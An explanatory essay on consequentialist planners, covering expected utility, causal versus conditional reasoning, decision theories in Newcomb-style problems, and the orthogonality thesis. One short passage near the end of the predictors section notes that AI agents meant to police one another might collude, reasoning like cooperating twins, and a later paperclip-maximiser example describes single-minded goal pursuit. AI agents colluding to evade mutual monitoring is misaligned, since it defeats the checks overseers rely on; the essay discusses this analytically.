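# Consequentialist planning: how an agent searches a causal model for actions that score highly on a utility function

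## The parts of a consequentialist planner

A consequentialist planner is an agent that chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes its utility function scores highly. Examples include a chess program that searches many moves ahead and a traveller who goes to an airport only because she wants to be in Oxford by evening. "Consequentialist" here describes only how the agent chooses. The planner doesn't have to accept the ethical theory of the same name, which holds that consequences make acts right or wrong, and its goal can be helpful or harmful, such as growing a crop or ruining one.

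Decision theorists have described consequentialist planning, programmers have implemented it, and psychologists have looked for it in animals and people. Much of the interest comes from the claim that the same method produces good decisions for any objective that takes little computation to evaluate and is feasible to search for.

A consequentialist planner has several parts that are easy to assume without noticing. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety, uses the example of a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. People often infer that such a machine would improve its own intelligence if it could. This assumes that the machine can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks futures by their number of paperclips, and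 that it then takes the action it forecasts will yield more. A machine that ranked futures this way but couldn't forecast would have no basis for choosing between actions.

### Four parts and one rule

A planner has a causal model: a description of how variables depend on one another, from which it can work out what would happen if someone set some of them from outside. It has a set of available actions. It has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers. And it has a search procedure, which goes through the options (or a promising part of them) and returns the best it finds. One rule joins the four:

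choose the action *a* that maximises Σₒ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

For each action, the planner lists the outcomes *o* that might follow, multiplies the probability of each by its utility, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the planner chooses the action with the highest total. The notation do(*a*) marks an intervention, meaning that the planner sets the action rather than just observing that it happened.

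Judea Pearl (2021) writes the rule in essentially this form in *Causation and Decision Theory*. He remarks that most work in decision theory has focused on U and on whether averaging is the right way to handle risk, with relatively little on P. Yet any criterion of rational choice, Pearl argues, has to draw on knowledge of how actions affect the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His preferences are ordinary, but his model leaves out the fact that studying raises the probability of passing.

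A planner can follow the rule even when its causal model is wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is harmless, but even if its search is flawless, it sets the pizza down in traffic.

A planner may also be unsure which of several causal models is right. In *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019), the planner averages an outcome's probability across the candidate models, weighted by its confidence in each, and uses that average in the rule. If the planner will act again later, an action can also be worth taking for what the planner learns from it. For example, a farmer might water one strip of a field just to find out whether watering helps. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an action is an intervention plus the variables the agent observes afterwards, and its value is the immediate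 utility plus a discounted term for the better choices the observation makes possible.

That paper treats utility as a variable inside the causal model. If we instead keep utility outside the model, as a separate scoring rule, the arithmetic stays the same and it is much easier to see what happens when only the objective changes.

### One grower, several objectives

Suppose a grower sees the season's weather and then decides whether to water her field. Dry and wet seasons each have probability 0.5. In a dry season, the chance of a good harvest is 0.2 if she doesn't water and 0.6 if she does. In a wet season, the chances are 0.8 and 0.9.

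The grower can respond to the weather she sees, so she needs a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. With two kinds of weather and two actions, there are four policies. Always watering gives a good harvest with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Never watering gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. Watering only when it is dry gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, and watering only when it is wet gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. These predictions do not depend on the grower's preferences.

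The planner ranks policies with a utility function. If a good harvest is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and watering subtracts nothing, each policy's expected utility equals its chance of a good harvest, and always watering scores highest. If each watering subtracts 0.3, always watering loses 0.3 every season, while watering in only one kind of weather loses 0.15 on average, because each kind occurs half the time. Watering only when it is dry then has the highest expected utility. A grower who wants the harvest to fail, perhaps to collect a generous insurance payout, scores a bad harvest as 1 and a good one as 0. If watering subtracts nothing, her best policy is never to water.

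| Policy | Good harvest worth 1, water free | Good harvest worth 1, watering costs 0.3 | Failed harvest worth 1, water free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | **0.75** | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Never water | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| Water only when dry | 0.70 | **0.55** | 0.30 |
| Water only when wet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The columns differ only in their scoring. They all use the same model and the same search, which consists of computing four numbers and picking the largest.

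Watering raises the chance of a good harvest by 0.4 in a dry season and by 0.1 in a wet one, so the best policy for a grower who wants a good harvest switches at those two prices. She should always water if the price is below 0.1, water only in dry seasons if it is between 0.1 and 0.4, and never water if it is above 0.4. Watering only in wet seasons is best under a different objective. If the grower wants the harvest to fail and a contractor pays her 0.3 for each watering, this policy scores 0.60, against 0.55 for always watering, 0.50 for never watering and 0.45 for watering only in dry seasons.

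The objective also determines how much the weather report is worth to her. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) defines the value of a measurement as the expected utility under the best policy that uses it, minus the expected utility of taking no action, minus the expected cost of acting. For a grower who wants a good harvest and pays 0.3 per watering, seeing the weather has a value of 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.05. If she couldn't see the weather, her best choice at that price would be not to water, which has a value of zero. If water were free, she would water whatever the weather, so seeing it would gain her nothing.

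### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

The grower with free water didn't need numerical utilities. She faces two outcomes and prefers one of them, so she only needs to choose the policy that makes it most probable. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (2019) sets out this rule for yes-or-no outcomes in general.

Once water has a price, there are four outcomes. At a price of 0.3, they are a good harvest without watering (utility 1), a good harvest with watering (0.7), a bad harvest without watering (0) and a bad harvest with watering (−0.3). The grower would rank them in the same order if the price were 0.05 or 0.6, but her best policy would change. At 0.05 it is always to water, at 0.3 it is to water only when it is dry, and at 0.6 it is never to water. Her ranking of the outcomes is therefore not enough to determine her best policy.

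The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same point with a numerical example. One gamble has an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and a second has an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. If the scores only rank the outcomes, changing the 5 to 10 misrepresents nothing, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes that gamble look better. So a planner that is uncertain what its actions will lead to needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

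Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a holidaymaker prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, it has utility 0.75. The endpoints are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would give Bangkok utility 4 without changing any of her choices. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

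This method assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on preference. As Levine states them, the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences do not run in a circle, small changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers. If an agent meets all four conditions, its preferences match the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

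The usual defence of the ban on circular preferences is that an agent who has them can lose money. If it would trade A for B, B for C, and C plus a small fee for A, it can end up where it started, minus the fee. The other conditions are more open to dispute. Many philosophers deny, for instance, that rationality requires anyone to have a preference between every two things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is devoted to rivals of expected utility.

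*Subjective Causality* (2024) extends the approach to causal models. It starts from an agent's preferences among interventions, including conditional ones like the grower's policies, which have the form "if this holds, do A, otherwise do B". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, with probabilities and utilities, such that the agent prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. These theorems show that an agent's preferences fit the rule. They don't show whether the agent actually computes expected utilities.

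### Many steps: states, horizon and regret

The grower's problem ends after one choice. The standard description of a problem with a series of choices is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities. These probabilities make up the transition model, the part of the causal model that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A learned transition model is usually called a world model, whether the agent stores it explicitly or its behaviour merely implies it.

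A plan's horizon is the number of steps ahead it covers. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) states the objective for a finite horizon as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over all the steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as the maximum expected utility principle, and it is the grower's rule with total reward in place of utility. Levine lets the utility function score a whole history at once, which is more general. For example, a grower who wanted exactly one good harvest in ten years could not express that as a reward per harvest unless the state included a count of good harvests so far.

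A longer horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose the grower has a tank that holds enough for one watering and cannot be refilled, and she cares about good harvests over two seasons. The state now includes the tank as well as the weather. This season is wet. If she looks only one season ahead, she uses the water, because it raises the chance of a good harvest from 0.8 to 0.9. If she looks two seasons ahead, she saves it. Using it now gives 0.9 expected good harvests this season and 0.5 next season with an empty tank, for a total of 1.4. Saving it gives 0.8 this season and 0.75 next season, for a total of 1.55. If this season were dry, she would use the water now, because that gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and saving it gives 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95.

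Regret measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. If each watering subtracts 0.3 from her utility, a grower who always waters gets 0.45 a season, while the best policy would get 0.55, so her regret is 0.10 a season. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) adds up this shortfall over repeated runs of the same problem, during which the agent may revise its policy. Over ten seasons, always watering would give the grower a total regret of 1, the value of one good harvest. Her total would be lower if she learned from the early seasons.

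### Searching forwards and backwards

Checking every policy is practical for one season. If the grower could choose any of her four watering rules on each of ten days, she would have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies to compare. Planners therefore need ways to search without trying every policy.

Forward search starts from the present state, predicts where possible actions would lead, and repeats the process from there. A chess program does this when it considers its moves, the opponent's replies, and its moves after that. Backward chaining starts from the outcome the planner wants and works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until it reaches something the planner can do now.

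The textbook chapter *Regression Planning*, whose title is another name for backward chaining, works through an example in which a robot fetches coffee for a man named Sam. The goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee. Only delivering coffee achieves this, and it requires the robot to be in the office with coffee in hand, so that becomes the new subgoal. The step before delivery must have been a move into the office with the coffee already in hand, because picking up the coffee happens in the coffee shop and leaves the robot there. The planner keeps working backward until it reaches a subgoal that is already true at the start.

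If the goal is instead both that Sam is satisfied and that the robot is holding coffee, the robot's final action has to be a pick-up after the delivery, because delivering coffee empties its hands. By working backwards, the planner determines this order before it considers any routes.

Backward search can produce a subgoal that is impossible to achieve, such as an object being in two places, because the action descriptions may not rule this out. Forward search wastes effort on states that are irrelevant to the goal. According to Monmouth University's *Intelligent Systems Lecture Notes*, which is faster depends on the number of options at each step and the quality of the heuristics. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how promising a partial plan is, which the planner uses to decide where to search next.

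Backward chaining suits goals that are either met or not. The grower who pays for water calculated forwards because she had no finished state to work back from, only higher and lower averages to compare.

### Planners and systems that only act as if they planned

Spiders build webs that catch flies, but natural selection produced this behavior without predicting that webs would catch flies. Spiders build good webs today because their ancestors that built good webs ate and reproduced. Arbital calls natural selection a "pseudoconsequentialist" because it produces designs that fit their consequences without using a model of those consequences. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may work the same way. It can play by repeating the moves that won before, without predicting what will happen if the paddle moves left.

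Such a system can be hard to tell from a planner until conditions change. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not immediately produce humans without the desires that birth control lets people satisfy without having children. Human genes still reflect what led to offspring in the ancestral environment. A planner whose goal was offspring, and whose model included contraceptives, would have changed its behaviour right away.

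We can test the grower in a similar way. Suppose she waters only in dry seasons because her parents did, and they paid for their water. At a price of 0.3, nobody could tell whether she was following a habit or calculating. If the water becomes free, a planner who knows this will start watering in wet seasons too, while a grower following the habit will still water only in dry ones and lose 0.05 a season.

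Arbital suggests another mark of a planner, at least of a very good one. People describe a weak chess program by its tendencies: it likes to push pawns, or it fights for the centre. The article argues that once a program plays better than any human, none of these descriptions works as well as simply saying that it makes the moves that win. A reader objects in a comment that two superhuman programs might still have recognisable styles, one attacking and one defensive, which an expert could tell apart without being able to beat either. The objection seems right, because often more than one move wins, and maximising expected utility allows any of the equally good options, which leaves plenty of room for style. But a strong planner should not choose a worse move because it suits its style.

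A thermostat is a simple system that seems to want to keep a room at a chosen temperature. Levine proposes connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat would then turn on the air conditioner, which would make the room colder and keep the air conditioner running. To keep the room warm after this change, an agent would have to keep track of what each device does.

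## Why the model must be causal

The grower in the watering example knew how likely a good harvest was in each kind of weather, with and without watering. Suppose a new grower takes over the field and has to learn this from the previous owner's records. He could see the weather before he decided, and he watered in 90% of dry seasons and 10% of wet ones. She has to order her water months ahead, so she chooses without seeing the weather. Over 1,000 seasons, half of them dry, his results would look like this:

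| Weather | Watered | Good harvests | Not watered | Good harvests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 450 | 270 (60%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Wet | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All seasons | 500 | 315 (63%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

Watering helped in both kinds of weather. But the watered seasons look worse in the bottom row because he watered mostly in dry seasons, when harvests tend to be poor.

If his notebook leaves out the weather, the new grower has only the bottom row. A planner that took 63% and 74% as the effects of its two options would never water, and would get a good harvest in 50% of seasons instead of the 75% it would get by always watering.

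Neither a better search nor a different goal would help. A grower who wanted the harvest to fail would see that it failed in 37% of watered seasons and 26% of unwatered ones, so she would water every year. The harvest would then fail 25% of the time, but it would fail 50% of the time if she never watered.

### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning gives the 63%, which is the share of good harvests among the seasons when the old owner watered. Intervening gives the 75%, which is the share there would be if someone watered regardless of the weather. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't necessarily do so.

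To get from one number to the other, we can write the probability of a whole season as a product with one factor for each variable, given the variables that directly influence it:

P(weather, water, harvest) = P(weather) × P(water | weather) × P(harvest | weather, water)

The middle factor is the old owner's habit. When the new grower decides for herself, his habit no longer operates, but the weather and the crop behave as before. So we delete the middle factor and keep the other two:

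P(weather, harvest | do(water)) = P(weather) × P(harvest | weather, water)

This is an instance of the truncated factorisation formula, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give in general form. If someone sets the variables X to the values x, the probability of a full list of values v is

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplying over the variables outside X,

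where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable i. Any list that disagrees with x has probability zero.

Averaging over dry and wet seasons with equal weights gives a harvest probability of 0.75 for do(water) and 0.50 for do(not water). Conditioning uses the same four harvest probabilities with different weights: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 for watering, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 for not watering. The weights differ because learning that the old owner watered makes it likely that the season was dry, but watering a field doesn't affect the weather.

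An intervention can also replace a factor with a new rule instead of a fixed value, which Richens and Everitt call a soft intervention. For example, "water only when it is dry" replaces the old owner's habit with a stricter one, and the formula then gives the 0.70 that this policy scored earlier.

### Drawing the problem

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams, which show which variables matter to a choice and what the agent knows when choosing. A causal influence diagram combines these with Pearl's causal networks. It has decision nodes for what the agent sets, utility nodes for what the agent is scored on, and chance nodes for the other variables. Solid arrows mark causal influence, and dashed arrows run into a decision from whatever the agent sees before making it.

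In the grower's diagram, weather and harvest are chance nodes and watering is a decision. Weather and watering both have arrows to the harvest, and the harvest has an arrow to utility. If water costs money, watering also has an arrow to utility. The old owner's diagram has a dashed arrow from weather to watering that the grower's doesn't. That arrow causes the trouble because it adds a second connection between watering and harvest, through the weather, which produces correlation that isn't due to any effect of watering.

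The decision node has no probabilities until the agent supplies a policy. Richens and Everitt point out that even a Markov decision process fits this format if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision and the total discounted reward as one utility.

### What a planner can learn from logs

A transition model learned from logs gives the probability of each next state among the cases where someone took a given action in a given state. A planner can treat these probabilities as interventional if two conditions hold. The logged state must include every common cause of the action and the next state (or at least enough information to account for the correlation those causes produce), and the logs must contain enough examples of each action in each state. If the notebook recorded the weather, the new grower could work out all four harvest probabilities and recover 0.75 and 0.50. But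 if the old owner had never watered in a wet season, she could not work out the harvest probability for that case, however long he had farmed.

Without data on the weather, more seasons wouldn't help either. The bottom row fits a world in which the weather drove the grower's choices and watering is good for the crop. It fits equally well a world in which he watered at random and watering lowers the chance of a good harvest from 74% to 63%. The best policies in these two worlds are opposite, but he can't tell from his records which world he is in. He can only work out a range for the chance of a good harvest under do(water). He watered and had a good harvest in 31.5% of all seasons, and he didn't water in 50%. Depending on how many of those unwatered seasons would have had a good harvest with water, the chance could be anywhere from 31.5% to 81.5%.

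She could settle it by tossing a coin each season and watering on heads. Dry and wet seasons would then be equally common among the watered ones, and counting would give 75% and 50%. A program that learns from its own actions often has a similar advantage, because only its inputs and perhaps a random number generator influenced its choices. But it must keep a record of all the inputs it acted on. If it chose using yesterday's forecast and logged only today's temperature, the forecast becomes a hidden common cause.

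Recording more variables doesn't always help. Suppose watering helps only by making the soil damp. If the grower compared watered and unwatered seasons in which the soil was equally damp, watering would seem to do nothing. She needs to adjust for the causes of the old owner's choice but not for the effects of watering. To tell these apart, she needs a causal graph, and Richens and Everitt note that data on how variables occur together don't in general determine one.

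### Newcomb's problem

Most decision theorists would agree with this, including those who think that agents should condition on their actions. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write that such an agent needs observations of similar agents facing the same decision with the same information. The old owner could see the weather, so his records don't qualify. The new grower's own decision to water tells her nothing about the weather, so conditioning on it gives her 0.75. The two methods give different answers only when an agent's own choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause.

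Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, distinguished an action's news value from its efficacy. Both average the utility of the action's possible outcomes. News value weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. Efficacy weights each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent were to perform the action. Evidential decision theorists maximise news value. Gibbard and Harper argued for maximising efficacy, as causal decision theorists do.

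The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

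Conditioning favours one box:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The causal calculation starts from the fact that the money is already either in the box or not. If p is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

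The disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these prizes conditioning favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. It also arises in the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), where an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

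The main argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually don't. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrational choices, and that everyone who won the million with one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Stalnaker (1980) accepts that an agent who has rationally taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. If it had taken one box, it should have bet on finding it. He thinks the agent still has no reason to regret its choice, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

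In ordinary English we sometimes reason backwards from a supposed act to its past causes. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who insists on a full night's sleep, so if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed earlier. Read that way, "if I had taken one box, the million would have been there" sounds true. The article allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they don't mean such conditionals that way. The do notation makes this stipulation explicit, since an intervention leaves everything upstream of the action unchanged.

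### The evidential reply

The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give a different argument for conditioning. On the evidential account, an action's expected utility is how desirable it is, all things considered. Causal theorists therefore have to say that a rational agent will sometimes choose a less desirable action over a more desirable one. A one-boxer could add that conditional probabilities are easier to obtain, since they need no experiments.

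The smoking lesion is a harder case for evidential theorists. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent that conditions on smoking treats it as evidence that it has the lesion, and so gives it up. This costs the agent $1,000 and doesn't lower its risk of cancer. The mistake looks much like the one in the grower's bottom row.

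The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what became known as the tickle defence. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge (the tickle), an agent can notice whether it has the urge. Once it knows, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so only the $1,000 matters to its choice. Conditioning on the urge removes the misleading correlation, just as conditioning on the weather did for the grower.

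Eells extended this to the agent's whole deliberation. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes how the agent calculates how desirable each action is, leans towards one, and then recalculates, taking that leaning into account. Eells held that an agent who monitors its own beliefs and desires well enough will get correct answers from evidential theory.

In Newcomb's problem, this agent takes both boxes. By the time it acts, it already knows what the predictor relied on, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what the predictor did. The defence therefore rescues evidential theory in the lesion problem, but an agent following the theory no longer wins the million, which was the strongest argument for it. The defence also requires the agent to know a lot about itself, and a planner whose choices partly come from processes it can't inspect may not know enough. Too much certainty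 is a problem as well. If an agent is certain that it will take both boxes, it can't compare its options, because the probability of a full box given that it takes one is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Wolfgang Spohn, conclude that an evidential agent with extreme enough prior beliefs about its own behaviour could be led to do anything.

### Intervening on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They propose that the agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor's prediction matches the agent's choice in the same way, because the predictor has worked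 out what the agent's procedure will do.

A functional planner therefore intervenes on the output of its procedure. Everything that depends on that output changes with it, including the prediction, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The lesion doesn't depend on what the procedure computes, so the planner smokes.

MacDermott and colleagues represent all three theories on one graph. They give each variable a second node for the mechanism that sets its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on this rule. An evidential planner conditions on the action, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. A causal planner intervenes on the action, which cuts the action off from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. A functional planner intervenes on the rule, which affects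 both the action and the prediction.

A less radical option is for a planner to keep the ordinary, physical notion of causation but choose its whole policy at once, as if it had not yet seen anything. In this graph, the policy affects the prediction, so this planner takes one box too. MacDermott and colleagues compare these planners on three problems, including a version of Newcomb's in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor adds the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million.

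| Planner | Newcomb | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, chooses an action | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Causal, chooses a policy | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the evidential planner takes both because it can see the money, so its choice is no longer evidence of what they contain. A functional planner that sees both boxes full leaves the $1,000 behind, which many people find absurd. But planners that would take both nearly always find the million missing. By MacDermott and colleagues' figures, they average about $11,000, while a planner committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever it sees the million averages $990,010.

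Only the twin problem requires the functional notion of dependence, and nobody knows how to build that notion into a planner. The planner has to suppose that its procedure returns an answer it doesn't return, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. It also needs a graph of both logical and physical dependence. Researchers can learn the effects of physical interventions from experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no comparable method for logical dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

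### Planning among predictors

For most planning, the choice of decision theory makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three theories give the same answer whenever an action is correlated only with its effects and the planner's own decision procedure. The grower's problem is of this kind, because weather and crops don't respond to forecasts of what the grower will do.

Insurers, rivals and lie detectors might predict an agent's choices before it makes them. In a case from Derek Parfit, a driver offers to rescue a man dying in the desert if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city, and she can spot a lie 99% of the time. A causal planner in his place that chooses one action at a time knows it will have no reason to pay after it arrives. It can't honestly promise to pay, so she leaves it there. An evidential planner has the same problem, because once it reaches the city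 it already knows it was rescued, and paying would only indicate that it has lost $1,000. A functional planner would pay, so it can promise honestly and gets the ride.

A causal planner has a remedy if it looks ahead. Before the prediction is made, its disposition can still affect the outcome, so it would accept a binding commitment to take one box or to pay the driver. It would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because it would have no effect on the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is damning that a causal agent would want to replace its own way of deciding. The encyclopedia describes a reply in defense of causal decision-making, which is that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

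Predictors also complicate learning. A planner could measure the effect of its choice by taking one box or both at random, but only if the predictor couldn't foresee the random choices. If the environment shows the planner a prediction of its next action, a planner that always does the opposite makes accurate prediction impossible. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the policy, for example on what the planner would do if it saw a full box. A Markov decision process can't represent this dependence, because its next state depends only on the current state and action.

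MacDermott and colleagues expect these situations to be more common for AI systems than for people, because others can copy or inspect a program. Some safety proposals rely on AI agents policing one another, in the hope that each will do best by reporting the rest. Agents that reason like the cooperating twins might collude instead.

### Revising the model after a surprise

A causal model can still be wrong, and a planner may find this out only by acting on it. *Unintended Consequences*, by Joseph Halpern, Evan Piermont and Marie-Louise Vierø, describes an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models. After each action, the agent raises the probability of models that made the result likely and lowers the probability of the others. If none of the models it thought possible could have produced the result, it switches to models it had given zero probability. The paper specifies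 in advance what the agent would believe in each such case, though the agent need not foresee the switch.

In the paper's main example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt the snakes until none are left. His utility falls by 2 for each level of snakes (0, 1 or 2) and by 1 if he pays the bounty. He expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and some escape. The snake level rises to 2, which leaves him with −5. His model could not produce that result, so he adopts one that includes breeding, and he withdraws the bounty.

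He learned of his mistake because his plan exposed it. The paper also imagines a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. Because they never skip the ritual, they never see the sun rise without it, and nothing they observe contradicts their model. In the paper's terms, this is a steady state, meaning that the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only observations that leave those beliefs unchanged.

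When chance affects the results, an agent may not even settle on one action. Suppose it is choosing between two levers and considers only two models. In one, the left lever pays 75% of the time and the right 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. In fact both pay 50%. If the agent keeps pulling the left lever, the results come to favour the model in which the right is better, so it switches. The right lever also pays only 50% of the time, so the results then come to favour the first model and the agent switches back. It goes on switching forever, because every result is possible under both models and so it never has cause to look for a third.

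The new grower could get out of her difficulty if she considered the right model. Suppose she gives equal probability to "watering harms the crop" and "his watering followed the weather", and leaves the field dry while she finds out. Under the first model, a dry field has a good harvest 74% of the time, and under the second, 50%. After ten good harvests in twenty seasons, the odds are about 14 to 1 that his watering followed the weather, and she should start watering. If she had never thought of the weather, she would have had the same disappointing harvests without learning that she should water.

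To allow for possibilities the agent hasn't thought of, the paper adds two numbers: the agent's estimate of how likely each action is to surprise it, and a guess at what a surprise would be worth. Such an agent will sometimes try an action just because it might reveal something new. It does so mainly when its familiar options score poorly, so the tribe would probably keep up the ritual, since it is already satisfied with its sunrises.

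## The argument that any tractable goal can be planned for

The grower who wanted her harvest to fail used the same causal model as the grower who wanted it to succeed, and she didn't need to be any cleverer. Several philosophers and AI researchers think this holds for planners in general. On their view, for almost any goal that an agent could feasibly plan for, there could be an agent that pursues it well and for its own sake. This claim is usually called the orthogonality thesis because it treats an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals as independent, like the two axes of a graph.

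### The paid paperclip maker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines that aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The argument from there has four steps:

1. "How many paperclips would policy π produce?" and "Which policy would produce many?" are factual questions.
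2. Someone who earned money for each paperclip could answer them well.
3. The answers don't depend on why anybody asks.
4. So an agent that simply wanted paperclips could answer them just as well, and would act on the answers.

In the notation of the grower's problem, the first question is what the expected number of paperclips is given do(π), and the second is what policy would make this number large. Few people would dispute that paid workers could manage this. Yudkowsky points out that they would still grow food and eat it, because they could see which other activities helped them make paperclips.

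The inference from the paid worker to the unpaid agent is easier to doubt. A critic may suspect that the agent would plan worse because it has only a ranking of outcomes by number of paperclips, without the worker's curiosity, fear of death and ordinary reasons for wanting money.

Yudkowsky therefore separates a weak conclusion from a strong one. The weak conclusion is that some possible agent pursues the goal. The strong conclusion is that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only hard part of its thinking is finding policies that score well. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this blind spot made it a worse planner than an equally well-equipped agent working for pay. Then the strong conclusion would be false, though the weak one would still be true.

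Yudkowsky also offers a counting argument for the weak conclusion. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be wrong. He concedes that the argument works equally well for any property. The argument also can't show that a given combination is possible, since even a huge collection of programs contains none that does something contradictory.

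### Hume, Bostrom and Armstrong

The first step of the argument goes back to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Yudkowsky needs only the modest claim that we can settle many facts without settling what is good. For example, we can see whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it would be good to go outside.

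On this view, a paperclip maximiser plans by answering only factual questions. "Melting down this car would yield more paperclips" is true or false regardless of what cars are worth. The machine never works out what is justified, so its success isn't evidence that paperclips are as worthy a goal as any other. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral truths.

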